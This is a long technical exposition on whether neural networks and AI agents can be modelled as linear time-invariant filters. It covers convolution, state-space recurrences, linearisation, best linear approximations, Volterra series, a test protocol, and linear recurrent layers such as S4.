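# Can an AI system's behaviour be predicted as a linear time-invariant filter?

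## Linear time-invariant filters and what they predict

A linear time-invariant (LTI) filter is a system whose response to any input can be calculated from its response to one brief pulse. Circuits of resistors and capacitors are approximately LTI, as are springs with dampers. An engineer who has recorded such a circuit's pulse response can calculate how it will change a piece of music. Much of signal processing and control engineering depends on this model.

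If an experimenter records how a linear time-invariant (LTI) filter responds to one small input, that record is enough to compute its response to every other input exactly. Alan Oppenheim calls this result "really kind of amazing" in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. Neural networks pass numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, with weights learned from data. Whether the same method works for a neural network depends on how close the network is to being linear and time-invariant.

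### The properties

A signal is a sequence of numbers in order of time, x_0, x_1, x_2 and so on. A system is any rule that turns an input signal x into an output signal y. Systems in that broad sense are, as Oppenheim puts it in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Signals and Systems*, "simply too general" to analyse, and the useful tools appear only once a system has some structure. An LTI filter has three properties:

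- Scaling: doubling the input doubles the output, and likewise for any other multiple.
- Additivity: the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone.
- Time invariance: delaying the input delays the output by the same amount and changes nothing else.

Scaling and additivity together make a system linear.

The lecture notes *Linear Time-Invariant (LTI) Systems* (2025) apply these definitions to very small systems. Squaring each input value is time-invariant but fails scaling, since doubling the input quadruples the output. Multiplying each value by its time index is linear but not time-invariant, because a pulse of size 1 produces an output of 3 at step 3 and 50 at step 50. Adding 1 to each value is not linear, even though its graph is a straight line, because zero input gives an output of 1 and doubling the input does not double the output. Neural networks contain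 many such constant offsets. The remedy is to run the model once with the input and once without it, and treat the difference as the output.

Scaling and additivity need separate tests. Many networks use the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This function passes any scaling test that uses positive multiples. Doubling the input, for example, always doubles the output. But it fails additivity, because the outputs for 1 and −1 add up to 1, while the output for their sum, 0, is 0. An experimenter who only turns one input up and down could miss this failure.

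Two more properties matter in practice. A system is causal if its output at any moment depends only on inputs up to that moment. It is stable if every bounded input produces a bounded output.

### From one pulse to every input

The unit impulse is the signal that equals 1 at time 0 and 0 at all other times. The impulse response, written g here, is the filter's output when the input is the unit impulse. Deriving the response to an arbitrary input from g takes four steps.

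1. Write the input as a sum of pulses: one of size x_0 at time 0, one of size x_1 at time 1, and so on. This is bookkeeping and uses no property of the system.
2. By additivity, the response to the whole sum is the sum of the responses to the separate pulses.
3. By scaling, the response to a pulse of size x_k at time k is x_k times the response to a unit pulse at time k.
4. By time invariance, the response to a unit pulse at time k is g, delayed by k steps.

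The result is the convolution sum:

y_t = Σ_k x_k g_(t−k)

The last step, which uses time invariance, saves the most work. The derivation in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Convolution* shows that a system that is only linear may respond differently to a pulse at each moment, so every response would have to be recorded. If the system is also time-invariant, one recording is enough. The converse also holds, so a system is linear and time-invariant if and only if its output is a convolution of this kind. Causality then means that g is zero before time 0, and stability means that the absolute values of g have a finite sum.

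Suppose a filter with the impulse response (1, 0.5, 0.25) receives the input (1, 0, −2). The first input value produces the impulse response unchanged. The second adds nothing. The third produces the same response two steps later, multiplied by −2.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the 1 at time 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Response to the −2 at time 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
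| Output | 1 | 0.5 | −1.75 | −1 | −0.5 |

Suppose a real network had this impulse response but gave −1.2 at time 2. The filter model would then have failed, but that number alone isn't enough to tell why. A pulse of −2 at time 0 would test scaling, and a pulse of 1 at time 2 would test time invariance. If the model predicted both responses correctly, the failure would be in additivity, meaning that the network's response to the two pulses together isn't the sum of its responses to each one.

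### The same filter by frequency

A second description of the filter uses sine waves in place of pulses. The Fourier transform of a signal x at frequency ω is the sum X(ω) = Σ_t x_t e^(−iωt), which measures how much of that frequency the signal contains. The convolution theorem relates the transforms of input, impulse response and output:

Y(ω) = G(ω) X(ω)

Convolution in time is thus multiplication at each frequency. The proof substitutes the convolution sum into the definition of Y and splits e^(−iωt) into e^(−iωk) times e^(−iω(t−k)), which separates the double sum into two factors. LibreTexts' *Linear Time-Invariant Models* gives the proof for a slightly more general transform. G(ω) is the frequency response. Its magnitude is the filter's gain for a sine wave of frequency ω, and its angle is the phase shift.

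The check needs only real numbers at two frequencies, zero and the highest that a sequence can contain. At frequency zero every weight in the transform is 1, so the transform is the sum of the signal. The input sums to −1 and the impulse response to 1.75. Their product is −1.75, which is also the sum of the five outputs. A signal at the highest frequency flips sign at every step, so the weights alternate between 1 and −1. The input then gives 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, the impulse response gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the output gives 1 − 0.5 − 1.75 + 1 − 0.5 = −0.75, which is again the product of the other two.

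*Mathematical Sine-Wave Analysis* uses the same two frequencies for a first look at the filter y_t = x_t + x_(t−1). The filter doubles a constant input and cancels an alternating one completely. It is therefore a low-pass filter, meaning that it passes slow changes and blocks fast ones. The filter in the table is a milder case, with a gain of 1.75 for the constant input and 0.75 for the alternating one. The first of these is its static gain, so if the input is held at 1, the output goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and stays there.

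Sine waves also provide a quick test of the LTI model. Once start-up effects have died away, a stable LTI filter turns a sine wave into a sine wave of the same frequency and produces no other frequencies. Squaring turns cos(ωt) into ½ + ½ cos(2ωt), a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency. New frequencies in the output are therefore evidence against the filter model, but they don't show whether linearity or time invariance has failed, because a linear system whose gain varies over time also creates them.

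### Filters with state

Many systems carry something forward from one step to the next, which engineers call the state. The state-space form of an LTI filter is

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

where h_t is the state, a list of numbers, and A, B and C are matrices. In *Mamba*, a paper on language models built from recurrences of this sort, Gu and Dao (2023) use "linear time invariance" to mean that these matrices stay the same at every step. Start with a state of zero and send in a unit pulse. The state becomes B, then AB, then A²B, so the impulse response at step k is C A^k B.

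With A = 0.5 and B = C = 1, the impulse response is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The input (1, 0, −2) now gives 1, 0.5, −1.75, −0.875, −0.4375, with later values continuing to halve. The first three values match the table, and the later ones differ only because this impulse response does not stop after three terms.

A system with state can still be a linear time-invariant filter. Its output for the same input can vary with what came before, because the convolution sum includes terms for earlier inputs. *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (François, Orvieto and Bach, 2025) shows that the output of a network with fixed A and B is exactly a convolution if its memory starts at zero. The filter model fails when earlier inputs change the effect of the next input, instead of only adding their own contribution to the output. This happens in Mamba, where the equivalents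 of B and C, and the size of the time step, depend on the current input.

A state left over from earlier inputs also adds to the output. In the example with A = 0.5, a state of 4 just before the first input adds 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, whatever the input is. Doubling the input then no longer doubles the output, but subtracting the output of a second run, with the same starting state and no input, removes the extra term exactly. Subtraction works less well in a nonlinear network, because the starting state can also change how the network responds to the input. Any measured response then applies to a particular operating point, which is the background input and state around which the experimenter makes small changes. Close to that point, a nonlinear system may still act almost like a filter.

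Stability depends on the eigenvalues of A. Each eigenvalue λ has a direction along which A multiplies the state by λ at each step. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010), in *Properties of LTI State-Space Models*, show that the state decays to zero from every starting point if and only if all eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. Memory lasts much longer when these magnitudes are close to 1. An eigenvalue of 0.5 halves the state at each step, while one of 0.99 takes 69 steps to halve it.

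A system can be unstable even if its input-output behaviour looks stable. Oppenheim and Verghese give an example with two state variables and eigenvalues of 2 and 0.5. When the variables are in the ratio 1 to 2, both double at every step, but the output weights them by −1 and 0.5, so their contributions cancel. The impulse response stays bounded while the state variables grow without limit. A filter fitted to inputs and outputs describes only the part of the state that the input can affect and that affects the output.

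### Time, input and output in an AI system

The experimenter has to choose what counts as time, input and output for an AI system, whereas a circuit already has physical time, an input voltage and an output voltage. These choices can determine the result.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for each candidate next token, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token position and move information between positions by comparing pairs of them, an operation called attention. A recurrent network takes its inputs one at a time and carries a fixed-size state from each to the next. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as something that perceives its environment, makes decisions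 and takes actions. Agents today are usually language models with access to tools.

The token is the most obvious unit of time. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines a language model as a control system on this basis. The state is the entire text so far, the input at each step is either a token from the user or nothing, and the output is the last few tokens. The definition is precise, but the system it describes is far from the state-space form above. The state grows with every token. Each new token comes from either the user or the model, whereas a filter adds the contributions of the input and the internal dynamics. The inputs are also not numbers. No token is twice the token for "cat" or the sum of "cat" and "seven", so scaling and additivity have no meaning until someone assigns numbers to the input.

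Experimenters can scale and add embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens inside the network. *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (2024) uses a slight change to the vector at one token position as the pulse. The output is the resulting change at later positions in the residual stream, the vector at each position that a transformer's layers read from and add to. Time invariance would require the response to depend only on the distance between the two positions. One of the paper's measures is the length of the change, but length alone is not enough to test additivity, because two changes of length 1 add up to a change of length 2 if they point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

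An experimenter can also write a number into the prompt, such as a price or a temperature, and vary it. Doubling the number from 10 to 20 changes the digits the model receives but does not give it a larger signal. If the output also doubles, the model has learned that behaviour from data, because the arithmetic of its first layer does not guarantee it.

"Small" also needs a definition, because a pulse of only a few tokens can be a large disturbance to the model. Bhargava and colleagues searched for short prompts that would make a chosen token the most likely continuation of a passage from Wikipedia, using models of 7 and 40 billion parameters. Adding four tokens or fewer was enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

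Even if a model's logits responded to an input as a linear filter would, its output probabilities would not. When the model chooses between two tokens with equal logits, each has a probability of 0.5. Raising one logit by 2 brings that token's probability to 0.88, and raising it by 4 brings it to 0.98. Doubling the input therefore increases the change in probability from 0.38 to 0.48, whereas a linear filter would double it to 0.76. The mismatch is worse if the output is the token the model picks, because that choice changes only at a threshold.

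The layers of a network can also be treated as time steps. In an ordinary transformer each layer has its own weights, so a disturbance at layer 5 is processed differently from one at layer 6, and there is little reason to expect time invariance. Looped models suit the idea better because they send their vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) describes the state after each pass as A times the previous state, plus B times a fixed input, plus a nonlinear remainder that contains the attention and feed-forward layers. Without the remainder, this is an LTI filter with a constant input.

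They used that filter to predict only whether the state would grow without bound. The spectral radius of the learned A (its largest eigenvalue magnitude) was 1 or more in training runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in runs that converged. Constraining A also kept a 140-million-parameter model from diverging, as it had without the constraint, which is better evidence than the correlation. But this evidence is only about stability. The experiments did not use the filter to compute outputs, and the filter leaves out the part of the network that does most of the computation.

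Prairie and colleagues state their condition in terms of the "spectral norm", which properly means the most that A can stretch any vector in one step. A norm below 1 is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) stretches some vectors more than tenfold at first, yet every state still decays to zero. For the positive diagonal matrices in Parcae, the spectral norm equals the spectral radius. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports spectral radii of 0.45 to 0.52 for three existing transformers converted into looped ones. The figure for a fourth model, Huginn-0125, is 0.24, but that model rescales its residual stream on every pass, so the linear analysis does not strictly apply to it.

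Some systems update on two timescales, and their memory can be long when measured on one but very short on the other. *Looped World Models* (2026) describes a network that predicts how an environment will change. The network runs several loops within each time step of the environment, then passes the final state to the next step. If the linear part halves a disturbance on every loop and there are eight loops per step, only 1/256 of the disturbance remains after one step.

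For an agent, a natural time step is one turn, which is either a message or a tool call with its result. The input might be an event, coded as 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, and the output might be a score or how often the agent takes some action over many runs. A single pulse is hard to deliver because what the agent does on one turn alters what it receives on the next, so the experimenter cannot hold the input at zero after the pulse.

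*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives a general form in which the next state is a function f of the present state, plus a function g of the state and input, plus noise. An LTI filter is the special case in which f multiplies the state by A, g multiplies the input by B, the output is C times the state, and there is no noise. Because g can also depend on the state in the general form, an error message on the first turn may have a different effect from the same message after ten failed attempts.

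## When theory allows a nonlinear system to be replaced by a filter

A nonlinear system can behave almost exactly like an LTI filter for some inputs but very differently for others. Engineers have two standard ways to choose a filter for it. Linearisation uses the system's slopes at one operating point and works for small changes around that point. The best linear approximation is the filter with the least mean squared error over a class of inputs, which may include large ones. The Volterra series adds products of input values to the filter, so it can describe nonlinear effects that the filter omits.

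### Linearisation around a fixed point

Suppose a system updates its state by a rule h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t). A fixed point is a state h* that stays the same as long as the input stays at some constant x*. Near that point, Taylor's theorem replaces F with its value plus its slopes times the displacements. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, write the result for a recurrent network as

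h_t − h* ≈ A (h_(t−1) − h*) + B (x_t − x*)

A and B are the Jacobians (matrices of first derivatives) of F with respect to the state and the input, respectively. Both are constant because the fixed point does not move, so this is the state-space form of an LTI filter whose state and input are displacements. For a smooth F, the neglected terms shrink roughly with the square of the displacement.

The one-unit network h_t = tanh(0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t) shows how this works. The function tanh is S-shaped. It is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. With no input, zero is a fixed point, and linearising there gives A = 0.5 and B = 1, so the predicted impulse response is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. After a pulse of 0.1, the filter predicts 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, and the network gives 0.0997, 0.0498 and 0.0249. After a pulse of 2, the filter predicts 2, 1 and 0.5, but the network gives 0.96,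 0.45 and 0.22.

Moving the operating point changes the filter. If the input stays at 1, the same network settles at a state of about 0.895, where tanh is almost flat. A falls to 0.10 and B to 0.20, so the static gain drops from 2 to 0.22. Each filter is correct for small changes around its own operating point.

Small errors at each step can also add up. When Smith and colleagues linearised trained networks around their nearest fixed points and ran the linear model forward, it drifted far from the real trajectory. They therefore used this standard method only to predict one step ahead, restarting from the network's true state each time.

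### The Hartman-Grobman theorem

The Hartman-Grobman theorem gives conditions under which a linearisation has the right qualitative behaviour over many steps. The fixed point must be hyperbolic, which means that A is invertible and has no eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1. The lecture note *Hartman-Grobman Theorem* gives the version for discrete time steps. Measure the state from the fixed point and hold the input constant, so that F depends only on the state. Then, in some neighbourhood of the fixed point, there is a continuous change of coordinates φ, with a continuous inverse, such that

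φ(F(h)) = A φ(h)

In the new coordinates, the nonlinear system is exactly linear. States that approach the fixed point under A correspond to states that approach it under F, and likewise for states that move away. Hartman (1960) published his work on the problem in *A lemma in the theory of structural stability of differential equations*. In *On the local structure of hyperbolic points in Banach spaces*, Palis credits Grobman with an independent proof.

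The theorem guarantees much less than a numerical prediction, because φ can bend and stretch the space. Zhang, Lu and Zhang (2017), in *Differentiability of the conjugacy in the Hartman-Grobman Theorem*, note that φ is in general not smooth, however smooth F is. It need not even be Lipschitz, so there may be no limit on how much it stretches small distances. Doubling the state in the new coordinates may therefore not double it in the original ones. The theorem also requires a constant input, so it covers how the state moves after a pulse has ended, but not how it responds to an input that keeps changing.

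An eigenvalue of magnitude 1 breaks the theorem because the linear part then neither shrinks nor enlarges a disturbance, and the neglected terms decide what happens. Compare two systems with a single state variable:

h_t = h_(t−1) − h_(t−1)³

h_t = h_(t−1) + h_(t−1)³

Both systems have A = 1 at zero, so they share the same linearisation, in which any disturbance lasts forever unchanged. Starting from 0.5, the first system falls to 0.29 after three steps and the second rises to 1.53. The same happens from smaller starting points, but more slowly. The lecture note's proof constructs φ iteratively, and each round shrinks the remaining error by a fixed factor. When an eigenvalue has magnitude 1, that factor reaches 1 and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

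Networks that store information tend to have eigenvalues close to 1, because a stored value must not decay. Smith and colleagues trained networks to remember three binary values, and the fixed points typically had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. The theorem still holds for an eigenvalue of 0.975, but the neighbourhood where it applies can be small. In the system h_t = λ h_(t−1) + h_(t−1)³, a disturbance dies out only if it starts below √(1 − λ), which is 0.71 for an eigenvalue of 0.5 and 0.16 for one of 0.975. Smith and colleagues add that non-hyperbolic fixed points have not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

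### Linearisation along a moving trajectory

Many systems never settle at a fixed point while they are working. An experimenter can still take slopes along the path that the system follows, but A and B then differ from step to step. The result is a linear time-varying system. Small changes obey scaling and additivity, but the response to a pulse depends on when it arrives. Shulman (2025), in *Bayesian Modeling and Estimation of Linear Time-Varying Systems*, describes such systems with an impulse response that has two arguments. In the notation used here,

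y_t = Σ_k g(t, k) x_(t−k)

where g(t, k) is the output at time t caused by a unit pulse k steps earlier. In *Nonlinear Continuous-time System Identification by Linearization around a Time-varying setpoint*, the slopes measured along a trajectory serve to reconstruct an unknown nonlinear system.

Shulman also defines systems that are "linear time-invariant in expectation". Their impulse response varies randomly, but its mean depends only on the delay since the pulse. An experiment that averages over many runs could therefore find a filter that predicts the average very well, even though no single run follows it. In Shulman's model, doubling the input doubles the mean output and quadruples the output's variance, so the same filter may predict a single run poorly.

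### The best linear approximation

Linearisation is of little use for the sign function, which gives 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at zero, where the function jumps. But larger inputs still go with larger outputs on average, and a line can capture some of that relationship.

To find the line, take a system whose output y depends only on the current input x, and subtract the mean from each. The mean squared error of the line ax is E[(y − ax)²], where E stands for the average over inputs. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives E[x(y − ax)] = 0, and so

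a = E[xy] / E[x²]

The gain is the cross-correlation of input and output (the average of their product) divided by the power of the input. For a system with memory, the same calculation works at each frequency. Schoukens and Tiels (2016), in *Identification of Block-Oriented Nonlinear Systems starting from Linear Approximations*, give the frequency response as

G(ω) = S_yx(ω) / S_xx(ω)

where S_yx measures how input and output vary together at frequency ω and S_xx is the input's power there. This filter is the best one only for the class of inputs over which the average runs. With sine waves as that class, a similar calculation leads to describing functions, a standard tool of control engineering.

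Ideally, a filter fitted to a memoryless system has no memory either. Bussgang's theorem guarantees this for Gaussian inputs, whose values at different times follow a joint bell curve. *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals* (Bussgang, 1952) shows that passing one of two such signals through a memoryless function changes their cross-correlation only by a constant factor, which is the same at every delay. This holds even when an amplifier clips the signal severely.

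*The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems* (Demir and Björnson, 2020) gives a short proof. Let x and z be the two zero-mean signals and U the function.

1. Write z as a multiple of x plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with x. The multiple is E[xz] / E[x²].
2. For jointly Gaussian signals, uncorrelated means independent. The remainder is therefore independent of U(x) as well, and the average of their product is zero.
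3. Only the multiple of x contributes to E[U(x)z], which equals a E[xz], with a = E[U(x)x] / E[x²].

If z is the same input at an earlier or later time, the theorem implies that a fitted filter needs only the constant gain a. *Using the Best Linear Approximation With Varying Excitation Signals for Nonlinear System Characterization* (2018) extends this result to inputs with a nonzero mean, where the gain depends on the mean and the variance.

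If the input is not Gaussian, the fitted filter can have memory that the system lacks. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon, 2016) shows this for the cube function. The best linear approximation had a flat frequency response when the input was Gaussian noise, but when the input was filtered uniform noise, the response varied with frequency and with the noise filter. The general condition is separability, which roughly means that the expected value of the input at one time, given its value at another, is proportional to that value. *Linear approximations of nonlinear FIR systems for separable input processes* (2005) identifies this property as necessary and sufficient for the best linear approximation of a nonlinear system with finite memory to be an adequate finite filter.

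### A good fit that does not carry over

The sign function shows that a good linear fit can be misleading. For a Gaussian input x with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average of x times its sign is 0.798s, the average size of x. Dividing this by the input variance, s², gives the best-fitting line a gain of 0.798/s, the value that Demir and Björnson derive. The line's output has a variance of 0.798² = 0.64 and the function's output has a variance of 1, so the line explains 64% of the variance whatever the value of s.

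Each measurement of this 64% at a different input strength uses a different filter, so an experimenter can't conclude from them that a single filter is fairly good throughout. The last column of the table shows what happens if the experimenter fits the gain once, at s = 1, and then keeps it.

| Standard deviation of input | Refitted gain | Variance explained after refitting | Variance explained by the gain from s = 1 |
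|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 64% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 64% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 64% | −191% |

At s = 2 the old filter does no better than a constant prediction of zero, and at s = 3 it does far worse.

How well a filter can replace a nonlinear function also depends on the input's mean. Demir and Björnson show that, for a differentiable function with Gaussian input, the gain is the function's average slope. The slope of x² is 2x, which averages to zero if the input has mean zero. The best filter then explains none of the output's variance, although the input completely determines the output. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the gain is 6 and the filter explains 95% of the variance.

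The part of the output that the filter doesn't explain looks like noise because it is uncorrelated with the input. It is still a function of the input, so repeating the input reproduces it. Schoukens and colleagues use this to separate it from random noise. They measure how much the output varies when the same input is repeated, then compare this with the variation between different inputs that have the same statistics. The same comparison could separate nonlinearity from random sampling in a language model.

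With more data, the uncertainty of a fitted filter vanishes even when the system is nonlinear (Ljung, 2001, in slides titled *Estimating Linear Time-Invariant Models of Nonlinear, Time-Varying Systems*). This happens because the estimate converges on the best linear approximation for the inputs in the data. Even a very precise estimate of that approximation can predict the output badly. The usual error bars may also be too narrow, because they assume that the unexplained part of the output is independent of the input. For the cube function under white Gaussian noise, Schoukens and colleagues calculate that the variance of the fitted gain is seven times what the standard formula gives.

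### Volterra series and fading memory

A Volterra series extends the convolution sum with products of past inputs:

y_t = g_0 + Σ_i g_1(i) x_(t−i) + Σ_i Σ_j g_2(i, j) x_(t−i) x_(t−j) + …

The first kernel, g_1, is an ordinary impulse response. The second, g_2, gives a weight to each pair of past inputs, and later kernels do the same for groups of three or more. The weights depend only on how long ago the inputs arrived, so the series is time-invariant.

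Halving the input halves the g_1 term and quarters the g_2 term, so the g_1 term usually dominates for small enough inputs. The filter g_1 is also the one given by linearising around zero input. The best linear approximation can differ from it. For y = x + cx³, linearising at zero gives a gain of 1, while the best linear approximation for Gaussian input with standard deviation s has a gain of 1 + 3cs², because the cubic term is correlated with the input.

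Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, established that the systems a Volterra series can approximate are those with fading memory. In such a system, two inputs that are close in the recent past give nearly the same output now, even if they were very different long ago. Boyd and Chua define this precisely by multiplying the difference between the inputs by a weight w that falls towards zero for older inputs. For every tolerance ε there must be a δ such that the present outputs differ by less than ε whenever the weighted difference stays below δ at all past times.

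In discrete time, their theorem covers any time-invariant system that has fading memory on inputs below some fixed size. A finite Volterra series can approximate the system's output to any desired accuracy, for all those inputs and at every moment. The approximation can be a polynomial in finitely many recent inputs. In continuous time, the theorem also requires a limit on how fast the input can change.

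This result strongly supports approximating a system with a Volterra series, but only weakly supports replacing it with a linear filter, because it doesn't guarantee that the product terms are small. Boyd and Chua also leave open how many past inputs a good approximation needs, and they knew of no general way to find one from measurements.

The theory of LTI filters also needs fading memory. If inputs can extend infinitely far into the past, a causal linear time-invariant system has a convolution sum if and only if it has fading memory. Boyd and Chua describe a system without a convolution sum, whose output depends only on the infinitely remote past. Any single pulse produces zero output, but a constant input of 1 produces a constant output of 1. They do not expect engineers to meet such a system.

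More ordinary systems can lack fading memory too. A peak detector, which outputs the largest input so far, is time-invariant, and small changes in the input change its output only slightly. But a single bump of height 1 raises its output from 0 to 1 permanently. Any Volterra series eventually returns to the constant it gave before the bump, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 at some point.

Systems with several stable states fail for a similar reason. A memory cell may hold 1 or −1 depending on an input that arrived long ago. Boyd and Chua prove that if a system's state has fading memory, two copies that start in different reachable states and then receive the same input must converge. Two memory cells holding different values do not. Schoukens and Tiels also exclude chaos and bifurcations from their linear approximation framework, which requires a repeating input to produce an output that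 eventually repeats with the same period, but they allow clipping and saturation. In *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits* (1985), Boyd and Chua observe that circuits with fading memory form a very wide class but exclude those with "truly nonlinear behavior".

A system outside this class can still act like a filter locally. Boyd and Chua note that a system near a well-behaved stable equilibrium has fading memory if its inputs are small enough. The memory cell may respond linearly to small inputs as long as none of them flips it.

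### Why one pulse is not enough

A single pulse reveals the whole impulse response of a filter, but it can miss a nonlinearity completely. Consider the system

y_t = x_t + c x_(t−1) x_t

If the only input is a pulse, then x_t or x_(t−1) is zero at every step, so their product is zero. The output is an exact copy of the pulse, whatever its size and arrival time. The system therefore passes every test of scaling and time invariance that uses one pulse on a background of zero.

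If a pulse of size a is followed one step later by a pulse of size b, the filter model predicts outputs of a and then b, but the real outputs are a and then b + cab. With c = 0.1 and pulses of 2 and 3, the second output is 3.6 instead of the predicted 3. In a language model, a word such as "not", which changes the effect of what follows it, might produce a term like cab.

The other methods can also miss the product. Linearisation around zero input gives the filter y_t = x_t. The best linear approximation for zero-mean white Gaussian input is the same filter, because the product of two independent inputs is uncorrelated with each of them. The nonlinearity appears only in the filter's error, which grows with the size of the input. With c = 0.1, the filter explains 99% of the output variance when the input's standard deviation is 1 and 50% when it is 10.

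If the background were nonzero, a single pulse would be enough to reveal the term. For example, if the input normally stays at 5 and c is 0.1, the response to an extra unit pulse is 1.5 followed by 0.5. The experimenter would find a different filter at each background level, which is a sign of nonlinearity even if each filter works well for small changes around its own background.

### A test protocol

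Before sending any pulses, the experimenter needs to fix the operating point and record the output without pulses. Repeating identical runs shows how much the output varies by chance. If little is known about the system, Schoukens and colleagues recommend measuring two periods each of as many different repeating test inputs as time allows. In a feedback loop, the experimenter also needs to add an input that the system's output does not influence.

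Four tests cover the main ways in which the filter model can fail.

| Test | What a filter must do | A system that fails | A system that passes but is not a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling: pulses of 1, 2 and −1 | Scale the response by the same factors | y_t = max(0, x_t) | y_t = x_t + c x_(t−1) x_t |
| Shifts in time: the same pulse at several times | Give the same response, delayed | y_t = t x_t | y_t = x_t² |
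| Paired pulses: several gaps and sizes | Give the sum of the two single responses | y_t = x_t + c x_(t−1) x_t | y_t = x_t + c x_(t−2) x_(t−1) x_t |
| Unseen inputs: new sequences, with the filter unchanged | Predict the output to within the noise | Each of the systems above, if the inputs vary enough | Any system that differs from a filter only outside the tested range |

The scaling test needs a negative pulse because max(0, x) passes with positive ones. The paired test needs four runs: one with both pulses, one with each pulse alone, and one with neither. The discrepancy is

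D = y(both) − y(first only) − y(second only) + y(neither)

For a filter, D is zero at every time step. Adding the run with neither pulse keeps a constant offset from being mistaken for nonlinearity. The way D changes with pulse size helps identify the cause of a nonzero D. If D comes from a product of two inputs, doubling both pulses makes it four times as large, and reversing the sign of one pulse reverses the sign of D. Changing the gap between the pulses shows how long they interact.

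Small pulses can disappear in the noise, and large ones can push the system away from its operating point. Schoukens and colleagues prefer to spread the input over time by adding many sine waves with random phases. They use only odd multiples of a base frequency and leave some of those out. A filter produces no output at the missing frequencies, so output at even multiples points to terms such as squares, and output at the omitted odd multiples to terms such as cubes.

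Predicting the system's responses to unseen inputs is the most demanding test, because it can reveal interactions among three or more inputs that tests on pairs would miss. The experimenter must fix the filter beforehand, since refitting it would hide changes in gain like those of the sign function. Some of the new inputs should resemble those the system will receive in use, and others should be stronger or have a different mean.

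Schoukens and colleagues ran such a test on an electronic circuit imitating a spring that stiffens as it stretches. They fitted a linear model to random inputs of one strength, and it approximated the output reasonably well. They then applied noise that slowly grew stronger. The model worked well while the input was small, but its errors became very large once the input exceeded the level used for fitting. Separate measurements at four input strengths showed that the circuit's resonance moved to higher frequencies as the input grew, a shift that no fixed filter can reproduce.

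The acceptable error depends on the purpose. Schoukens and colleagues discuss a diesel engine whose nonlinear distortions were about a tenth the size of its linear response. They concluded that an engineer could still design a controller from the linear model, allowing for errors of up to 10%. The measurement covered one engine speed and fuel setting, with inputs that moved the actuators by only 0.7% of their maximum position.

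## Networks built around linear recurrences

Some neural networks contain components that are exact LTI filters. Their designers use the state-space form as a layer, and after training, the matrices A, B and C stay the same at every time step. Scaling, additivity and time invariance therefore hold by construction for inputs of any size, so nobody has to test them. It remains uncertain how much of the network's behaviour these filters explain.

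### One layer, two ways to run it

*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4, a layer built around a linear recurrence, for sequences of 10,000 steps or more. A computer can run S4 as a recurrence or as a convolution, and the results are the same if the state starts at zero. The recurrence updates the state once per input, and the computation per step does not grow with the length of the sequence. The convolution first calculates the layer's impulse response, then applies it to the whole input at once.

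The convolution suits training because the whole sequence is available in advance, so the hardware can process all positions in parallel. For text generation, where each output becomes the next input, the recurrence works better. On a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, an S4 language model generated 48,000 tokens per second. A transformer of about the same size generated 800 per second but predicted the text slightly better.

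Gu and colleagues used the filter description to adapt a trained network to a lower sampling rate. S4 derives its A and B from a continuous-time filter, using a step size Δ that represents the time between samples. If a recording has half as many samples per second, a larger Δ should give nearly the same filter. Their network recognised spoken words with 98.3% accuracy at the original sampling rate. With a larger Δ and no retraining, it reached 96.3% at half that rate.

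The linear recurrent unit, from *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023), is a simpler layer in which A is diagonal. Each number in the state decays by its own factor, so the impulse response is a sum of geometric sequences. The factors can be complex, which makes the sequences oscillate as they decay.

### Why the whole network is nonlinear

An S4 network runs many of these filters side by side, mixes their outputs at each position and applies a nonlinear function before the next layer. That function alone breaks additivity. Suppose a filter with the impulse response (1, 0.5) feeds into max(0, x). A pulse of 1 at time 0 gives 1 and then 0.5, and a pulse of −1 at time 1 gives only zeros. With both pulses, the filter's output is 1, −0.5, −0.5, so the final output is 1, 0, 0, whereas the separate final outputs add up to 1, 0.5, 0.

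A deep S4 network is nonlinear but still time-invariant, because it applies the same function at every step. If its filters are stable, it also has fading memory, so a Volterra series can approximate it.

Gates add another nonlinearity. Gu and Dao describe two related architectures, H3 and Hyena, whose gates multiply the filter's output by numbers computed from the current input. If those numbers are proportional to the input, doubling the input quadruples the output.

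### How far back a fixed recurrence can reach

Even within one layer, a fixed linear recurrence has a limited memory. François and colleagues studied the task of outputting the input from K steps ago. The ideal impulse response is 1 at delay K and 0 everywhere else. A recurrence with S numbers in its state can only produce

g_k = b_1 a_1^k + … + b_S a_S^k

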